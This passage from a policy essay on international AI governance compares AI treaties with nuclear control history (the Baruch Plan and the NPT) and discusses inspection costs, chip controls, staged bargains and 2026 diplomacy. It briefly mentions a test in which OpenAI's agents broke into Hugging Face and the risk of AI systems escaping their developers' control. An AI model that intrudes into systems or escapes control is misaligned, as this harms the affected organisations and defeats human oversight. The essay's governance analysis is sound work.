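| Stop a forbidden run | Have the national regulator order it, or withhold new chips | Chips that need regular permission to work |

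The work in the middle column would not be expensive. The IAEA's verification budget works out to about $50,000 per inspection. A 100-day training run could begin and end between yearly visits, so inspectors would need to come about four times a year. At that price, visiting 1,000 data centres four times a year would cost about $200 million annually, less than 0.03% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

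These measures would show roughly who could train a leading model, but would give much weaker evidence of what anyone was training. On that basis, two rivals could reasonably accept a duty to report large clusters, but I doubt they should accept a strict limit on capability, because each would have to take the other's word about what it was training. Governments that want such a limit later should start funding the technology in the right-hand column now.

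### How a failing inspectorate would show

The clearest sign that a member was breaking the rules would be a model whose abilities no declared training run can explain. The nuclear equivalent is missing plutonium. A new algorithm could also explain the model's abilities, so inspectors would have to investigate before accusing anyone. Another warning sign would be a chip register in which manufacturers reported selling many more chips than owners reported having.

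The agency's own reports might show other signs, such as inspectors getting into only the least sensitive sites. During 2026, for example, Iran allowed visits to its Bushehr power plant but kept inspectors out of its other declared facilities. A growing backlog of open questions would also be a reason to worry, though some delay is normal. In 2021 the IAEA had yet to finish checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol. If journalists and intelligence agencies discovered most of the violations, the inspectors would be checking the wrong places or lack the power to inspect the sites that matter.

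The delay between finding a breach and imposing a penalty may matter most. The IAEA's board took fifteen months to refer Iran to the Security Council after finding it in breach. In that time, a developer could complete four 100-day training runs in a row. An AI agreement would have to set its first penalties, such as a halt to chip deliveries, in advance and apply them automatically unless a large majority of members voted to stop them.

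## Getting states to agree: timing, bargains and order of steps

Automatic penalties work only if states have accepted them beforehand, and the state that leads in a technology has the least reason to accept limits on it. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand atomic energy over to an international authority, but the plan was never adopted. In 1968 it agreed with the Soviet Union on a more modest treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country has since joined.

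### The first American plan

In January 1946 a State Department committee asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. Historians call their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the chairmen of the committee and of the consultants. It rejected the idea most people started with, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors.

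Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so a ban would rest largely on trust. Inspectors would also fall behind the engineers they were checking. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank, and few good scientists would want such a job. Above all, governments that ran these plants would suspect one another, which would give each of them a reason to cheat.

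The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on explosives. States could run power stations under licence, using "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb. People believed in such fuel at the time, but it does not exist (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Inspection would become much easier, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could get far ahead by seizing the ones on its territory.

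The plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) follows the same reasoning. If only one project may train large models, inspectors who find another large training run don't have to work out its purpose. Uranium had few other uses in 1946, but companies use AI chips for many ordinary tasks, so inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from other work in a busy data centre.

Under the plan, the United States would give up its secrets in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The United States would give up its bombs last, and the plan set no date for it to stop making them.

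### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but added penalties, fixed in advance by treaty, for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator. Baruch argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for debate.

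Several prominent Americans, including Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the fight over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond without asking the Security Council, and no voting rule would make a great power submit to punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". But Baruch had made so much of it in public that he could hardly drop it.

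Another change favoured the United States more. One of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would reveal its deposits while the Americans kept their bombs. Wallace complained that the Soviets could bargain only with what the Americans did not know about their research and their uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before it decided whether to go ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

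### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. Within six months, each government would pass laws to punish violators on its own territory, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June. In return for a promise, the United States would have lost its whole advantage in three months. *Soviet's Proposal*, another newspaper report, describes how the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with a list of earlier weapons bans that had failed.

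| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | An international authority | An international authority, with more room for private mining | States, which promise not to make weapons |
| When American bombs go | In the last stage, with no date | Once the control system works | Within three months |
| What happens to violators | Other states get an early warning and decide | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | Each state punishes its own, and the veto stays |

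The Soviet position softened a little during the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin in November that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for lacking any international control. Stalin let him add permanent inspections under the Security Council. By December Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

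Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By early 1947 the plan no longer had any prospect of adoption, according to OSTI's *International Control*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

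### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the attempt had so many causes of failure that removing one would not have saved it.

The most direct cause is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He started a crash programme in August 1945, right after Hiroshima. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is one man's recollection, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time. He risked nothing by making concessions on inspection while the veto made agreement unlikely.

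Many American officials did not want a deal either. They saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and expected the American monopoly to last for years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that Soviet industry could not come close to repeating it. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

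Inspection would have been a problem even for willing governments. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have shown American bombers where to find Soviet atomic sites. Iran makes a similar complaint about inspectors today.

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because its terms looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation did write in 1946 that any controlling body would "in reality" probably be American.

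The evidence suggests that the terms were not the main problem and that a better negotiator would also have failed. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition. Baruch had inherited that feature from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, so dropping his veto clause would have left it in place. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine a different outcome only in unlikely circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race.

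After the talks failed, some people found force more attractive. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. No president tried this, but states that fail to agree on AI may also consider attacking each other's data centres.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the early 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Neither superpower wanted this, because a bomb in a third country's hands endangered both. Each could already destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so a few more bombs of its own no longer gave it much advantage. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in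 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

The treaty treats countries differently according to a date. Any state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Each group made promises to the other:

- States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.
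- The nuclear-weapon states promised not to pass their weapons on, to share peaceful nuclear technology, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. The other four never did. The treaty is probably only part of the reason, since Australia, Japan and West Germany also had American protection and so had less need for a bomb.

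The superpowers found the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to accept than the Baruch Plan because it let them keep their weapons and restricted everyone else. This unequal treatment is also the main complaint against it. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to join and tested a nuclear device in 1974. The treaty's promise of disarmament has no deadline, and all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. The other members had one source of leverage, because the treaty originally ran for only 25 years, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely without getting a date for disarmament in return.

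### Whether AI offers a similar bargain

According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see a plan for AI as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. They also conclude that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain by holding back together.

MacAskill's plan for an AGI project 52% owned by the United States fails the first test, because China would probably see it much as Stalin saw Baruch's authority. Restraining the United States within a group of allies could still be worth doing, but it would not be an agreement between rivals.

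The second condition is harder to meet for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little security once a country can reliably strike back, whereas nobody can see where the strategic value of AI would level off. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) similarly argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude one matters enormously, while AI's value rises continuously. If so, a country would have good reason to refuse to stay in second place, because it could fall further behind in ways that matter.

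The risk of AI accidents might give states a reason to agree even when one is far ahead. Mutual vulnerability in the 1960s came from the threat of deliberate attack, which required both sides to have strong forces. But if an AI system that escapes its developer's control can do damage anywhere, the United States is exposed to Chinese mistakes however large its lead, and China is exposed to American ones. Both would then gain from common safety rules now, but governments have to believe in the danger first. In 1946 they had seen Hiroshima, while the accident risks from AI are, as Zaidi and Dafoe write, subtler and more dependent on theory.

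The United States and China also have more to trade than the two sides did in 1946. The United States could relax its controls on chip exports. China could admit inspectors to its data centres and stop its developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, which no American law can do. The United States could not take the chips back if China broke the deal, so it would probably want to deliver them in small batches or supply chips that need regular authorisation to keep working.

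### When to ask

Zaidi and Dafoe find that when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics already seems to be in crisis, governments will consider plans that would normally look naive. Both conditions held in 1945, but only briefly, and the American government gave up on its own proposal less than a year after Hiroshima. The consultants wrote their plan in about seven weeks, while many of the scientists who might have improved it were busy arguing about a domestic atomic energy law. Officials who want an AI treaty should therefore have a draft ready before an accident creates wider support for one.

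Asking states to agree before the technology exists may be better still. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. Nobody knows whether an early approach would have worked, but it would have reached Stalin before he committed to a crash programme.

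An agreement to prevent a certain kind of AI from being built at all has to come before countries build it. Once two countries have each built superintelligence, an agreement between them could only limit how they use it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, when the superpowers had learned to fear each other. Its history seems to favour waiting, which makes it a poor guide when the aim is prevention.

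### A small club or every state

Belfield's partnership of democracies, MacAskill's nine founders and O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, are all small clubs. Members of Chips for Peace would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and jointly restrict chip supplies to non-members. Small groups agree faster and keep secrets better. Critics, including Emery-Xu and colleagues, warn that such clubs divide the world into countries with the technology and countries without it, as the nuclear treaty did.

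António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants a framework that includes every country. This would be fairer and would leave developers fewer places to move to. But most states have no frontier developers to restrain, and any state that has them can refuse to join. In 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union's abstention decided the outcome.

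One compromise, based on the nuclear treaty, would be for the states that have the capability to agree on a text and then open it to everyone. For AI, the first group would have to include the United States, China and the main suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Leaving out allies can offend them. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, offended Britain and France in December 1945 when he went to Moscow to discuss atomic energy without properly consulting them. Other countries would also want something in return for joining, such as access to models or a vote on the safety rules, and they should ask for it before they sign.

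### A science panel, rules or inspectors first

Supporters of starting with science cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN bodies founded it in 1988, its first assessment came out in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Governments that have approved an IPCC summary cannot easily dismiss it later. But agreement on the science did not make governments cut emissions quickly, and the 1992 convention set no binding limits.

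The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reported in July 2026, serve as individuals, and governments do not approve its text line by line. The panel can therefore work faster and speak more bluntly, but governments have less of a stake in its conclusions. On 21 September it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

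Scientific agreement is not enough to produce a treaty, and governments can sometimes reach one without it. The members of the 1946 Commission, including the Soviet Union, agreed on most technical questions, such as the central role of uranium, but never agreed on a treaty. Governments signed the ozone treaty while scientists still disagreed about the damage. A panel on AI would be most useful if it supplied what a treaty needs to refer to, such as an agreed test for a dangerous capability or an estimate of how fast training is becoming more efficient.

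Gromyko's plan shows that starting with rules is a weak approach when nobody can check compliance, though the approach appeals to those who think talk about institutions wastes time. According to the Commission's draft findings, reproduced in Wilson Center (1946), a ban alone could not ensure peaceful use and had to be part of a treaty with a full system of control.

Starting with inspectors has the opposite problem, because states must reveal their secrets before they know what they will get in return. The Soviet Union objected to this in Baruch's plan. Rivals could reduce this problem by disclosing comparable facts on the same day. For example, the United States and China could exchange lists of their largest data centres through a third party that releases neither list until it has both.

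### How large each step should be

A simple calculation shows why negotiators divide agreements into stages. Suppose a government would gain 1 from a completed agreement but lose 9 if it made all its concessions and the other side then cheated. If *p* is the chance that the other side is honest, the government should go first only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9,

which requires *p* to be above 90%. Now suppose that it divides its concessions into ten equal steps and stops at the first breach. The first step risks only 0.9, so the condition becomes

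p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.9,

and the government can start if it thinks the other side is more likely than about 47% to be honest.

This assumes that a dishonest partner cheats at the first opportunity. A patient one would behave well until the most valuable step, so it is better if no single step matters far more than the others. Both plans in 1946 had such a step, the surrender of the American bombs. The Americans wanted it last, the Soviets wanted it first, and neither side changed its position in six months, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes. An AI agreement could spread the risk more evenly, since governments can register chips, admit inspectors and lower a training limit a little at a time. They can't do this with secrets, because a rival that has learned a training method will still know it if the agreement ends.

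### An interim agreement or a final one

Governments will accept more if they can reconsider soon, and nobody knows enough about future AI to write permanent rules. MacAskill therefore proposes temporary terms, like the ones Intelsat began with. One danger is that the stronger side benefits from every delay in replacing them. Another, shown by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is that weaker members may agree to make a fixed-term treaty permanent without getting enough in return, and so lose the chance to demand at renewal that the stronger members keep their promises. The members of an AI treaty could set conditions for each renewal from the start, for instance that countries that gave up frontier development have received the access they were promised.

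### Limits on development or a ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. MAGIC's moratorium would do something similar by limiting training compute. The yearly limit on capability growth that OpenAI's founders suggested would slow development without stopping it.

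Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Institute, asked governments in September 2026 for a narrower halt on only the most dangerous capabilities. He singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also wants licences required before both development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm, and the exclusion of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A country with a large market could adopt all of these without a treaty, but a halt in one country would not stop developers elsewhere.

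Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, so no rule could specify how to build one safely. A ban is also easy to explain, but it is hard to draft because nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists. Negotiators would have to ban something measurable, such as training runs above a certain size. Recursive self-improvement is even harder to police, since from the outside it may look like ordinary programming at an AI company. A ban therefore needs stricter verification than a licensing system, and anyone who cheats has more to gain.

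There is some evidence of public support. The Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it has been shown to be safe and controllable, or should never build it. The Institute was campaigning for this position, and the survey doesn't show how many people would accept a ban if China seemed likely to break it. In 1946, the public also favoured international control of atomic energy, until spy scares and fears for the "atomic secret" weakened that support. Scientists kept explaining that there was no single secret, but they convinced few people.

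### The case against global governance

Horowitz and Kahn argue that comparing AI to nuclear weapons inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. They think a medical regulator should deal with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagrees and has called for an international institution to govern AI.

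Sector rules are enough for most of the harm AI does today, and a government can write them without other governments' consent. But medical and banking regulators would have had no reason to monitor the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Trump's objection is political, and it may be narrower than it sounds. The week he rejected international governance of AI, his government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. The United States could therefore refuse to give the UN authority and still make a deal with China, though the dialogue commits the two countries only to talks.

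### Where diplomacy stood in November 2026

| Event | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|
| Declaration by 22 countries led by Finland and Norway, 21 September | A principle, that AI must stay under human control |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue, 25 September | Further talks |
| Letter from some 400 scientists, October | Nothing; it asks governments for an international body |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Voluntary promises by governments and seven companies |
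| Guterres's call for a framework, November | Nothing; it asks states to agree on one within a year |

None of these is legally binding, and the White House Accord is voluntary too. One binding treaty on AI does exist, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in 2024. It requires members to protect human rights and democracy when AI is used, but it lets them exempt national security and sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

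The Paris declaration has the most detail. The companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of interrupting their models, according to Libnanews (2026). Evaluations should cover misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. This flexibility makes the declaration easier to join but harder to turn into a common rule.

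On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported Guterres's deadline. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to press for it. Britain may have a better opportunity in 2027, when it chairs the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a priority for that year.

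The easiest binding rule to agree on may be a duty to tell other governments about serious AI incidents. The Paris declaration calls for better incident reporting, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for better disclosure on 23 September. The United States and China already have a channel for such reports. States would also reveal far less by reporting incidents than by allowing inspections. The rule would have to cover victims as well as developers, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it.
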